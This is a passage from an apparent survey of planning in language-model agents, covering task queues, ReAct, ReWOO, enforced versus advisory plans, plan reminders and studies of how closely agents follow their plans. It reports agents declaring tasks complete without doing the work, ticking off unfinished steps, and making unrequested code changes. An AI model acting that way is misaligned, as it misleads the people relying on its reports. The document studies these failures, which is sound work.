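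Nakajima gave GPT-4 the system's code and had it write an article about the system, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. Among the risks it lists are this kind of overload and the possibility that essential tasks are neglected because the model ranks them wrongly. Its proposed remedies include interim milestones and a record of which tasks must come before others.

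BabyAGI can repeat work because its task-creation prompt omits all finished tasks except the last. The prompt lists the unfinished tasks so that the model can avoid duplicating them, but the model can still create a task that the agent completed several cycles ago. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) reports a similar problem in AutoGPT, which could get stuck in a loop or go off task without detecting it. The paper suggests adding a second agent as a supervisor.

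Newer agents still repeat themselves. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its own plan for cutting a product's price by 10%. It calculated the new price correctly but, instead of saving it, kept cutting the price until step 30. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted runs in which an agent made an identical tool call at least three times in a row. One model did so in 12.4% of runs and another in 28.9%, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

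Neither early system had an independent test of whether its work was finished. According to LangChain's guide, its version of BabyAGI will run forever without a cycle limit. Even an empty queue doesn't end the program. An empty queue would be weak evidence of success anyway, since it shows only that the model has run out of tasks. AutoGPT stopped when the model issued a completion command, so the model decided whether its own work was finished. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which tested other GPT-4 agents, needed rules for ending runs in which an agent looped or declared the task complete without doing anything.

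### Early measurements

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested AutoGPT-style agents on simulated shopping and household tasks, using the task description as the goal. With GPT-4, the agent bought the right product in 24% of 50 shopping tasks and completed 48.5% of 134 household tasks. Smaller models trained to imitate successful behaviour achieved 22.7% and 30.6%. With GPT-3.5 or Claude, the agent succeeded in at most 14% of shopping tasks and about 8% of household tasks. The open model Vicuna scored zero on both because it could not produce replies in the required format.

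Showing GPT-4 five suggestions from the imitation model raised its shopping score to 32%. But the agents had at most 20 steps for shopping and 35 for household tasks, so these results provide little evidence about whether they could pursue a goal for long.

*GAIA* (2023) compares GPT-4 inside AutoGPT with GPT-4 alone on a set of 466 questions for AI assistants. AutoGPT got 14.4% of the easiest questions right, against 9.1% for GPT-4 alone. It did worse on the middle level, at 0.4% against 2.6%, and neither answered any of the hardest questions correctly. Across all levels, AutoGPT scored about 4.7% and GPT-4 alone about 4.2%. AutoGPT took 7.6 minutes on average to answer one of the easiest questions, while GPT-4 alone took about 11 seconds.

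The loop therefore added a lot of time and hardly any accuracy, even though it gave GPT-4 access to tools. The researchers suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 might be partly responsible. These scores are now only of historical interest. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 in a different scaffold, on a public subset of 165 questions.

### What later task stores added

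Nakajima changed the design in a later version, BabyCatAGI. According to E2B, a company that provides infrastructure for agents, BabyCatAGI creates tasks only once and then works through them, so the queue doesn't grow. Each task can also depend on earlier ones, so that the program can supply their results when it executes the task. This makes BabyCatAGI similar to plan-and-execute designs, in which one model call writes a plan and others carry it out.

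Claude Code first gave its model a to-do list tool called `TodoWrite`. Each item had a status of pending, in progress or completed, according to Anthropic's *Todo Lists*. Finished items stayed on the list until the whole group was done, so the list showed the model what it had already completed, which BabyAGI's task-creation prompt did not. But each call rewrote the entire list, so a call could drop or reword an item, as in BabyAGI.

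The replacement has separate tools for creating and updating tasks. Each update changes a single task, identified by a fixed number. To delete a task, the model has to set its status to "deleted", so leaving a task out of an update doesn't remove it. Claude Code has used these tools by default since version 2.1.142, according to the Japanese edition of the page, Anthropic's *Todo リスト*.

Tasks can now also block one another, which helps prevent bad ordering. If "remove the old framework" depends on the three conversions, the agent can't claim it until they are finished, even if it seems urgent. But the model sets these dependencies itself and can leave one out.

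Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, that lets several agents share a task list. A lead agent creates the tasks, and teammates with separate contexts work on them. When a teammate finishes a task, it can claim the next one that has no owner and no unfinished dependencies. The scaffold locks a file during each claim so that two agents can't take the same task. BabyAGI didn't need a lock because it executed one task at a time. Agents that lack the task tools coordinate by sending messages instead.

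A claim covers only the task, however, so two teammates converting different test files may both edit the shared setup code. Because agent teams do not give each member a separate copy of the project, Anthropic advises users to divide the work so that each teammate has its own set of files.

Claude Code also stores its task list on disk. BabyAGI kept its queue in memory and lost it when the program stopped, although the stored results could survive in a database. A resumed Claude Code session still has its tasks, including any bad ones. The tasks also survive compaction, according to the blogger dsebastien's notes, and the user can have several sessions share one list by setting a variable when starting them.

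None of these additions would have kept the folder argument out of the queue in cycle 3. The model could have created the task, claimed it and marked it as completed in the proper order. But Claude Code lets the user attach a hook, a small program that runs when an agent creates or completes a task and can refuse the change. A hook could compare the public functions with the original and stop the agent from marking the task as completed while they differ. The agent would already have added the argument, but it would find out about the violation in cycle 4 instead of after every other task in the queue. A hook that blocked the task's creation would have to recognize the violation from the task's description alone.

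## Planner, executor and replanner

Plan-and-execute designs, which BabyCatAGI resembles, decide on the steps before carrying them out. The main alternative is an agent that chooses one action at a time and doesn't have to write a plan.

### Choosing one action at a time

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of the one-at-a-time loop. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". At step *t*, the agent's context *cₜ* contains its earlier actions and what it observed after each. An ordinary agent picks its next action from a fixed set *A*, which might include "open drawer 1". A ReAct agent picks from the larger set *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* contains every possible piece of text. A text from *L*, which the researchers call a thought, doesn't change the environment. The scaffold adds it to the context (*cₜ₊₁* = (*cₜ*, thought)), and the model reads it before making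 its next choice.

A thought can contain a plan, such as "convert the shared setup code first, then the 40 files", but the plan is only a passage in a growing transcript. The model can replace it with a new thought at any step, and compaction can remove it.

Yao and colleagues tested the ReAct loop on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model PaLM-540B completed 71% of 134 tasks with the best ReAct prompt, and 45% with the best prompt that left out the thoughts. Without thoughts, agents often lost track of the state of the house or failed to break the goal into parts. In question answering, some ReAct agents got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

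The written reasoning may also contribute less to performance than these scores suggest. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance mainly to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the test tasks.

### Why a stored plan helps over time

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village of 25 characters, all run by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers gave the model the time of day and the background of a character named Klaus, and asked what he should do. It had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, which makes no sense as a schedule even though each answer is plausible by itself.

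The researchers addressed this by having the model plan each day. The model divides the day into five to eight parts, each with a place, a starting time and a duration. It then splits these into hours, and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The scaffold stores the plan in the same memory as the character's observations. As the day goes on, the model decides whether the character should continue with the plan or react to something it has just seen. If the character reacts, the model rewrites the plan from that moment on. With a plan, Klaus has lunch at noon, works in the library at one and goes for a walk at three.

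The repeated lunches look more like forgetting than a change in preference, because the prompt apparently left out the earlier meals. A note that Klaus had already eaten might have worked as well as a plan. A plan is more useful than a note when an agent has to do something at a later time. One character invited 12 others to a Valentine's Day party, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, four expressed interest when the researchers interviewed them but had not put the party in their plans for the day.

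To measure what each part of the system contributed, the researchers interviewed characters with some kinds of memory switched off, including reflection (the general conclusions the model draws from its observations). A hundred people ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used in chess.

| Version | Score |
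|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or plans | 25.64 |
| Answers written by human crdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or plans | 21.21 |

Plans account for 1.24 points, the difference between the second and third rows. No version removed only plans, so their value to a character that also reflects is unknown. All versions answered from memories that the full system had built over two simulated days, so the ratings measure how convincingly a character talks about its life. The researchers never ran the village without plans to check whether characters would, for example, eat lunch several times a day.

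### From one prompt to separate roles

The simplest way to get a plan from a language model is to request one in the prompt. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual instruction to "think step by step" with one to devise a plan and then carry it out. They hoped to prevent skipped steps, which they had found in 12% of a sample of arithmetic problems. GPT-3's average accuracy on six sets of such problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%, and to 76.7% when the prompt also gave advice about variables and intermediate results. The model wrote the plan and solution in a single reply, without tools, so nothing unexpected could happen between planning and execution.

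*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) assigns planning and execution to separate components. A planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs, using placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. For the invoice library, one step might be "run the export tests and call the output #E1" and the next "explain the failures in #E1". Workers then run the tools and fill in the placeholders, and a final model call, the solver, uses the plan and the results to write an answer.

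ReWOO uses fewer input tokens than ReAct because it needs only two main calls, while a ReAct agent rereads everything at each step. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt has *F* tokens and each of the task's *k* steps adds *s* tokens. ReAct's input then totals *kF* + *sk*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens, and ReWOO's totals at most about 2*F* + *ks*. For *F* = 1,000, *s* = 200 and *k* = 10, that is 19,000 tokens for ReAct and at most about 4,000 for ReWOO. On six sets of questions, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher.

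Because the planner finishes before it sees any results, the colleague's comment in the build log could not affect a ReWOO plan. Neither could a real discovery, such as a test file that no longer exists. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, warn that an executor with a fixed plan may blindly follow it after a search returns nothing. They added replanning to a web agent, which completes the usual set of roles:

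1. The planner receives the user's goal and writes a list of steps.
2. The executor turns a step into concrete actions, such as clicking a link.
3. The scaffold collects the results.
4. The replanner receives the goal, the earlier plans and actions, and the current state, and writes a new plan for the rest of the task.

In *Plan-and-Act*, the planner also replans after every step the executor takes. Other scaffolds can replan only after a failure, or never. Replanning raised the agent's success rate by 10.31 percentage points to 53.94% on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites. It also gave the agent a kind of memory. A first plan to follow a software project's top contributor can't include the person's name, but the next plan can once the agent has found it.

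A plan that the model rewrites at every step does little to hold the agent to its earlier decisions. The planner reads each page before writing the next version, so a page that makes another course of action look better can change the plan.

Dividing the work can still help. In *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single models with planner-executor pairs that updated the plan at every step. On tasks from four real websites, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 20.4% to 44.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 36.0% to 40.7%. Using a larger model as the planner helped more than using a larger one as the executor. Since the plans changed constantly, the gains can't come from sticking to a plan. Extra model calls and a clearer division of labour are more likely causes.

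### Advisory and enforced plans

An advisory plan is text that the model sees and can depart from. With an enforced plan, the scaffold's program carries out the order, so the model cannot skip a step. The same plan for the invoice library can be either:

```
plan ← [1. convert the shared setup code,
        2. convert and run each test file,
        3. remove the old framework,
        4. compare public functions with the original]

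ADVISORY
repeat:
    action ← MODEL(goal, plan, history)
    if action is "finished": stop
    add action and its result to history

ENFORCED
for each step in plan:
    repeat until CHECK(step) passes:
        action ← MODEL(goal, step, history)
        add action and its result to history
        if attempts have run out: stop and report failure
```

Suppose the colleague's comment leads the model to add the new argument to `export_invoice`. Under the advisory plan, the model can report the work finished once the tests pass, without comparing the public functions. Under the enforced plan, the model can still add the argument during step 2, because the program fixes only the order of the steps. But the program will reach step 4, where the check fails until the agent removes the argument. To prevent the change altogether, the scaffold would need a further restriction, such as letting the agent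 edit only test files during step 2.

Enforcement also depends on who may change the plan. If a replanner rewrites the remaining steps after each result, the program enforces the latest version, which may no longer include the comparison.

The web agent in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* has an advisory plan. A planner writes it once, from the goal and a screenshot of the first page, and the executor receives it at every step along with the current page. Codex's plan is also advisory. ReWOO enforces its plans, and so does *RunAgent* (2026), which translates a plan written in ordinary language into a structure that a program interprets step by step. For instance, a "for all" instruction becomes one sub-step per item, which would prevent the agent in the migration from converting 38 files and overlooking two.

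*ActionEngine* (2026) combines the two approaches. A model writes the plan as a Python program, which the scaffold runs one block at a time. When a block fails, an agent that works one action at a time takes over until it has solved the problem, and it may edit the block or change the plan. This is a sensible design, but it stops enforcing the plan in the situations where the agent is most likely to stray from it. In the invoice library, the flexible agent would take over when the three export tests failed, and would then read the colleague's comment.

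### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared agents under three conditions:

- In the first, a plain ReAct agent received the task and no plan.
- In the second, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, and the same ReAct loop then received it as advice.
- In the third, the model chose a type of plan, and the scaffold passed the task to a program that enforced plans of that type.

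There were four planning modes. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the goal into subgoals and smaller tasks. In search, the model writes several plans, the scaffold tries each one from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best attempt without seeing the correct answer.

The tests used 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 from WebArena and 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. They were run on three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Stronger models may follow their plans more closely.

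A program checked whether each agent with an advisory plan had kept to the plan's structure. It first removed any steps that did not correspond to an action, then matched the rest to the agent's actions. The structure counted as preserved only if every remaining step had a match and the matches came in the planned order. Extra actions in between were allowed, so an agent that planned to fetch a mug from the countertop, wash it and put it in the coffee machine could look on a second countertop along the way. An action could count as a match even if it failed.

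| Benchmark | Model | Preserved, all plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27.4% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| | Qwen | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| | Gemma | 21.5% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 44.6% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| | Qwen | 36.1% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| | Gemma | 28.2% | 24.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 25.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 21.2% |
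| | Qwen | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| | Gemma | 12.1% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 67.9% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% |
| | Qwen | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% |
| | Gemma | 61.4% | 65.9% | 53.9% | 52.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three benchmarks, but Gemma preserved only 12.1% of its plans on SWE-bench. Agents did much better on WebArena. Oota and colleagues attribute this to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. But their detailed results give averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, and two of the three models wrote longer plans on WebArena than on Mind2Web, so the reason for the better results is unclear.

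Agents preserved longer plans less often in almost every case. This is partly because a single missed step counts as failure. An agent that carries out each step in order with probability 0.8 would preserve 33% of five-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. The decline on ALFWorld was steeper. Many of the long plans there were hierarchical, and agents preserved between 0.8% and 11.4% of the hierarchical plans.

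Low scores don't always mean that an agent made a mistake. A sequential plan explicitly allows revision, but the program still compared the agent's actions with the original steps. With a search plan, an agent that finds the tomato in the first place it looks has no reason to carry out the rival plan. Judging the structure is hard for people too. Two annotators who read 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each annotator was about as low, at 0.31 and 0.34. The percentages are rough estimates, but they would have to be very far off for these agents to be reliably following advisory plans.

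### What enforcement adds

Advisory plans made little difference to whether agents succeeded. Compared with having no plan, they raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six, never by more than five points. Enforced plans often did better, as DeepSeek's success rates show:

| Benchmark | No plan | Advisory plan | Enforced, predefined | Enforced, mode chosen by the model | Enforced, best single mode |
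|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |

The headline gains, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench, come from comparing the advisory plan with the best single mode. The researchers identified that mode only after running all four on every task.

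They did not score the order of steps in the enforced runs because the program guarantees it. The agent can still fail to reach the end of the plan. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had 13.65 parts on average. The agent completed about two of them and finished the whole plan in only 0.5% of tasks. This was still DeepSeek's most successful mode on SWE-bench, so carrying out the full plan cannot explain its success.

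Search has an advantage because it makes several attempts, 3.35 on average. To see how much this mattered, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct agent three times per task and had the same judge pick the best attempt. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek reached 52.6% this way, and 60.0% when a task counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, compared with 91.8% for search. Repetition therefore explains only part of the gain, and the variety of the plans probably matters as well. On SWE-bench, three plain attempts and a judge reached 41.0%, only about three points below the hierarchical mode. The hierarchical mode also tends to use more tokens than an advisory plan.

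Search also requires a task that the agent can restart. A coding agent can try three migrations, each in its own copy of the invoice library, but an agent that has emailed a customer cannot take the message back.

The predefined mode is the most useful comparison for judging whether holding an agent to its plan helps, because it makes one attempt and never revises the steps. It beat the advisory plan in nine of the twelve combinations, tied in one and lost in two. Gemma gained the most, rising from 15.3% to 51.5% on ALFWorld. DeepSeek lost ten points on WebArena, where a fixed plan may not suit pages the planner hasn't seen. The comparison isn't exact, because the advisory plans were whichever type the model had chosen. It suggests that enforcement usually helps these models, but that DeepSeek's benefit is much smaller than the headline figures.

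### Choosing the wrong kind of plan

Models were poor at choosing a planning mode. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the model succeeded less often when it chose the mode for each task than when it used the best single mode for every task. When DeepSeek wrote advisory plans for household tasks, it usually made them sequential. It rarely chose search, which worked best on those tasks when it was enforced.

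The models may have favoured certain modes whatever the task. Oota and colleagues tested this by shuffling each model's choices at random among the tasks, which kept the overall mix of modes the same. The shuffled choices did about as well as the real ones. The differences ranged from 2.5 points in favour of shuffling to 0.9 points against it, and none was statistically significant.

More reasoning before choosing a mode did not reliably help, and on ALFWorld it lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 72.1% to 65.6%. Adding eight worked examples of tasks and suitable modes then raised the rate to 81.2%, but gains on the other benchmarks were at most 5.4 points. Plan quality was also not a reliable guide to which mode would succeed. On ALFWorld, a judge model gave DeepSeek's advisory plans an average score of 2.84 out of 3 and its search plans 2.53, although search succeeded almost twice as often.

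## Repeating the plan in the model's context

A scaffold that doesn't enforce a plan can still keep showing it to the model. An agent usually writes its plan near the start of a run, and by the 40th step dozens of tool calls and their outputs separate the plan from the next action. With re-injection, the scaffold or the model copies a stored goal or plan back into the context at intervals, so a recent copy is always near the end.

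### Reminders, to-do lists and scratchpads

Re-injection can work in several ways:

```
REMINDER
every 5 steps:
    add the stored plan to the end of the context

TO-DO LIST
when MODEL rewrites the list:
    save the new list
    add the new list to the end of the context

SCRATCHPAD
when MODEL writes a note:
    save the note
when MODEL opens the notes:
    add the notes to the end of the context
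```

A fixed reminder always has the same wording, so it can't lose a constraint. But it doesn't show progress unless the scaffold adds a line such as "now at step 2". In the invoice library migration, the reminder at file 23 would contain the same four steps as the reminder at file 1.

A to-do list can show what the agent has finished. But if the model drops the task "compare the public functions" when it rewrites the list, as could happen with BabyAGI's queue, it will probably copy the shorter list from then on.

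A scratchpad can hold more than either, but a model that has lost track of a rule may see no reason to open it.

### Manus's to-do file

Manus, a commercial agent for general tasks, keeps a to-do list of this kind. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how the agent creates a file called `todo.md` for complex tasks and rewrites it as it completes each item. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and Ji, whose team built Manus, warns that an agent can forget its earlier goals or wander off topic over that many calls. Rewriting the list puts the goal back at the end of the context, which is meant to avoid the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models use information in the middle of a long text less than information at either end.

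Ji's explanation is plausible, but the post doesn't compare Manus with and without the list. Rewriting the list may also help because the model has to identify what it has finished and what comes next.

According to a later report, about a third of Manus's actions went on updating the list, which would be about 17 of the 50 calls in a typical task. This figure isn't in Ji's post and probably comes from a webinar, discussed in *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), in which Ji explained how Manus's scaffold had changed since the post. If so, it is a developer's rough estimate. A reminder inserted by the scaffold would avoid most of this overhead, because the model doesn't have to make any calls for it.

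Keeping one copy of the plan at the top of the prompt and updating it there would be tidier but more expensive. The company that runs the model can reuse its computation from the last call only up to the first change in the prompt. Ji gives Claude Sonnet's price at the time as $0.30 per million tokens for reused input and $3 for new input. With 60,000 tokens of history, an edit near the top would raise the cost of reading that history from about 2 cents to 18 cents. Adding the plan at the end keeps the history reusable but leaves outdated copies in the context.

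Repetition can also cause errors. Ji reports that when Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because its context is full of earlier ones. Manus counters this by slightly varying the wording and format of its records.

A to-do list is also unreliable if the agent ticks off steps it hasn't finished. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, warns that coding agents can ignore a written plan, skip steps and report a feature as finished when its main behaviour is missing. The lab recommends having the agent keep the plan in a separate file, and review, test and tick off each step before starting the next. But the agent can ignore this instruction too, unless a program runs the tests before accepting a tick.

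### How closely coding agents follow a plan

Researchers tested reminders with SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold for repairing software. They analysed 21,120 runs on real bugs from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The runs used four models (GPT-5 mini, Devstral-small, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) and eight versions of the plan in the system prompt. Newer models may respond differently.

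The standard plan has four phases. The agent finds the relevant code (navigation), writes a test that triggers the bug (reproduction), changes the code (patching) and checks the change (validation). The researchers scored each run from 0 to 1 in three ways:

- Coverage measures how many of the planned phases the agent carried out.
- Order measures how far it kept to the planned sequence.
- Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't contain.

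The published overall scores closely match the geometric mean of the three in most cases:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose an agent carries out all four phases and adds no others, but its order score is only 3/4. Its compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91. When the researchers told Devstral-small to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it usually reproduced the bug first anyway, so its successful runs scored 0.99 for coverage and 0.75 for order. Extra phases lowered its compliance to 0.84.

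On SWE-bench Verified, the plans had these effects:

| Plan in the system prompt | Effect on the number of bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fell for all four models, most sharply for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | Fell for all four models |
| No validation phase | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, only slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
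| Summary of changes added at the end | Hardly changed, except for a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching before reproduction | Rose from 191 to 196 for DeepSeek-V3, fell moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose for all four models |

The small differences in this table could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran the standard plan three times on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 mini's result changed between runs on 99 of them, and DeepSeek-R1's on 213. Without a plan, each of the four models fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had missed with the standard plan, but only 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers excluded problems with unstable results. The reordered plan's effect also became negligible, with success rates of 38.3% before and 38% after. The benefit from reminders remained after this exclusion.

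DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. The model wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs when the plan omitted reproduction and in 413 runs when it included a summary of changes, and SWE-agent ended many of these runs early. These failures show that a small change to a prompt can disrupt a model's tool calls, but they provide little evidence about whether the plan itself was good.

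### Why a plan can help without being followed

DeepSeek-R1's performance fell the most when the researchers removed the standard plan, even though it hadn't followed the plan closely. Without the plan, both DeepSeek models usually went straight from finding the code to patching it, and then stopped. The researchers suggest that the plan had kept the models' reasoning focused on the task. For example, a model that has just read about validation might think harder about whether a patch will work, even if it never runs a test.

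The results with reminders suggest the same thing. Reminders made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. The other three models complied about as much as before, but fixed more bugs with reminders than without them. The researchers observed that reminders kept agents from starting side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. The experiment didn't test reminders of the same length with different content, so a short note restating the bug might have worked as well as the plan.

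A high compliance score doesn't prove that an agent is following the plan in its prompt. With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases in order, and GPT-5 mini went through many of them, presumably because both had learnt to work this way in training. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs had significantly higher compliance for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed runs tended to have slightly higher compliance than its successful ones.

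Models did respond to what a plan left out. When the plan omitted only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, and fixed fewer bugs as a result. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. The researchers concluded that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan.

A to-do list that has lost an item may do similar harm, because every later copy suggests that the missing step is unnecessary.

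Even a sensible step, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, can backfire. In some SWE-agent runs with a plan, the model wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept patching the code to satisfy it. Without a plan, it fixed the bug because it skipped the test. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* reports a related problem: on 200 tasks in which the code needed no change, recent models made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped somewhat, but then they wrongly left the code alone when an earlier repair had fixed only part of the bug.

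### Does an old plan still affect the model?

An agent can act in line with its plan without using it, because the latest tool output may suggest the same action. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked inside the model instead. They compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text, with and without the plan in its context. Their method, replay pairing, has four steps:

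1. An agent takes one action in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores, and then receives a request for a step-by-step plan.
2. The agent writes the plan and continues the task. Before each action, the researchers record its hidden states, *h*_A.
3. They replay the same actions and observations to the model, but leave out the request and the plan, and record the hidden states again, *h*_B.
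4. They calculate the contrast, 1 − cos(*h*_A, *h*_B), which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, the average contrast over 80 tasks was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 one action later. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the average over 20 tasks fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068. Before the plan, the contrast was practically zero, as it should be when the two histories are identical.

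This doesn't mean that the model had forgotten the plan. The two histories also differed in length and structure, and Mehta and Datta didn't test whether irrelevant text of the same length would produce a similar contrast. The replay also included comments the agent made after writing the plan. If the agent wrote "next I need to wash the mug", that part of the plan was in both histories, which would reduce the contrast even if the model was still relying on the plan.

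In Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before acting, the contrast instead grew during the run, to about 0.13 at the latest steps measured. This result came from an exploratory set of only 15 tasks with longer runs, so it isn't a clean comparison with Llama. It does show that a plan's influence can last beyond one action in some models.

Mehta and Datta also examined 31 runs in which a judge model found that the agent had departed from its plan. In 74.2% of them, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the first departure. Across all 31 runs, it did so an average of about four and a half steps before the departure. This is weak evidence that fading causes departures, because the contrast usually falls early and would often fall before a mistake anyway.

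### Keeping only the plan

Mehta and Datta then removed old messages from the context to see whether keeping the plan would protect the agent's performance. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 household tasks five times under each of four conditions:

| What the context contained | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| Standing instructions and four recent messages | 33 of 150 | 22.0% |
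| The same, with the request for a plan and the plan itself | 31 of 150 | 20.7% |
| The same as the second row, with occasional reminders of the plan | 37 of 150 | 24.7% |

In the last condition, a program used the model's hidden states to estimate when the plan's influence was fading, then added a reminder. Each run received about six reminders.

Losing the history clearly hurt performance, and keeping the plan did not obviously make up for it. The best and worst of the three shortened contexts differ by only six runs, which could easily be chance. The gap between full history and the shortened contexts is much larger. The drop from 56.7% to 22.0% would be almost three standard errors even if all five attempts at a task always ended the same way, which would leave only 30 independent results per condition.

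More precise estimates are impossible because the researchers no longer had the results of individual runs, the launch settings or the limit on the number of steps. The contexts also differed in length. Removing old messages deleted actions and observations along with the plan, so the test can't show how much damage losing the plan caused by itself.

In a separate test on 30 tasks, Mehta and Datta found no benefit from repeatedly inserting the plan. The number of tasks solved with and without the extra copies differed by at most one. Differences between the plans may explain why the SWE-agent experiment had a different result. SWE-agent's plan was a general method for repairing software, written in advance by people who knew the work. In ALFWorld, the model's plan had to name objects and places, and in the replay experiment the model wrote it after a single action, when it had seen little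 of the house. If the plan was wrong about where a mug was, repeating it wouldn't help the model find the mug. The test was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### The task state around a plan

To work out what to do next, an agent needs a record of what has already happened as well as its plan. Suppose a household agent plans to take a mug from cabinet 1, wash it and put it in the coffee machine. After 15 steps, it has found cabinet 1 empty and searched two others. If the scaffold deletes those observations but keeps the plan, the agent will probably go back to cabinet 1. Repeating the plan may even make this more likely, since the plan names that cabinet.

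The migration agent needs its task queue and scratchpad for the same reason, since the instruction "convert and run each test file" doesn't include which 22 files it has finished or what it learnt from them. Mehta and Datta recommend keeping the goal, constraints, recent observations, important tool results and unfinished subgoals together.

Manus makes much of this information recoverable instead of keeping it all in the context. Ji explains that the scaffold can drop a web page's text if it keeps the address, or a document's text if it keeps the file path. Manus also leaves failed actions and error messages in the context, so that the model is less likely to repeat those actions. Both measures preserve information that repeating the original plan would not restore.

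A plan can also include what an agent has learnt. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), a coding agent attempts a task, then writes a short plan of the main steps, dependencies and constraints to guide its next attempt. With GPT-5, this improved performance by a relative 7.2% over a strong basic agent. The gain doesn't come from planning alone, since the agent had already attempted the task once. But that attempt also let the agent describe the actual task in its plan, where it would have had to guess at the start.

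Repetition is most promising when the plan is sound and the model still has the facts it needs, but so much text has followed the plan that the model has trouble using it. The SWE-agent results fit this case, as does the finding by Shen and colleagues that agents rarely broke a rule the user had repeated in the latest request. Repetition can also restore a constraint that compaction has removed, if the scaffold copies it from a stored original rather than from the model's latest summary.

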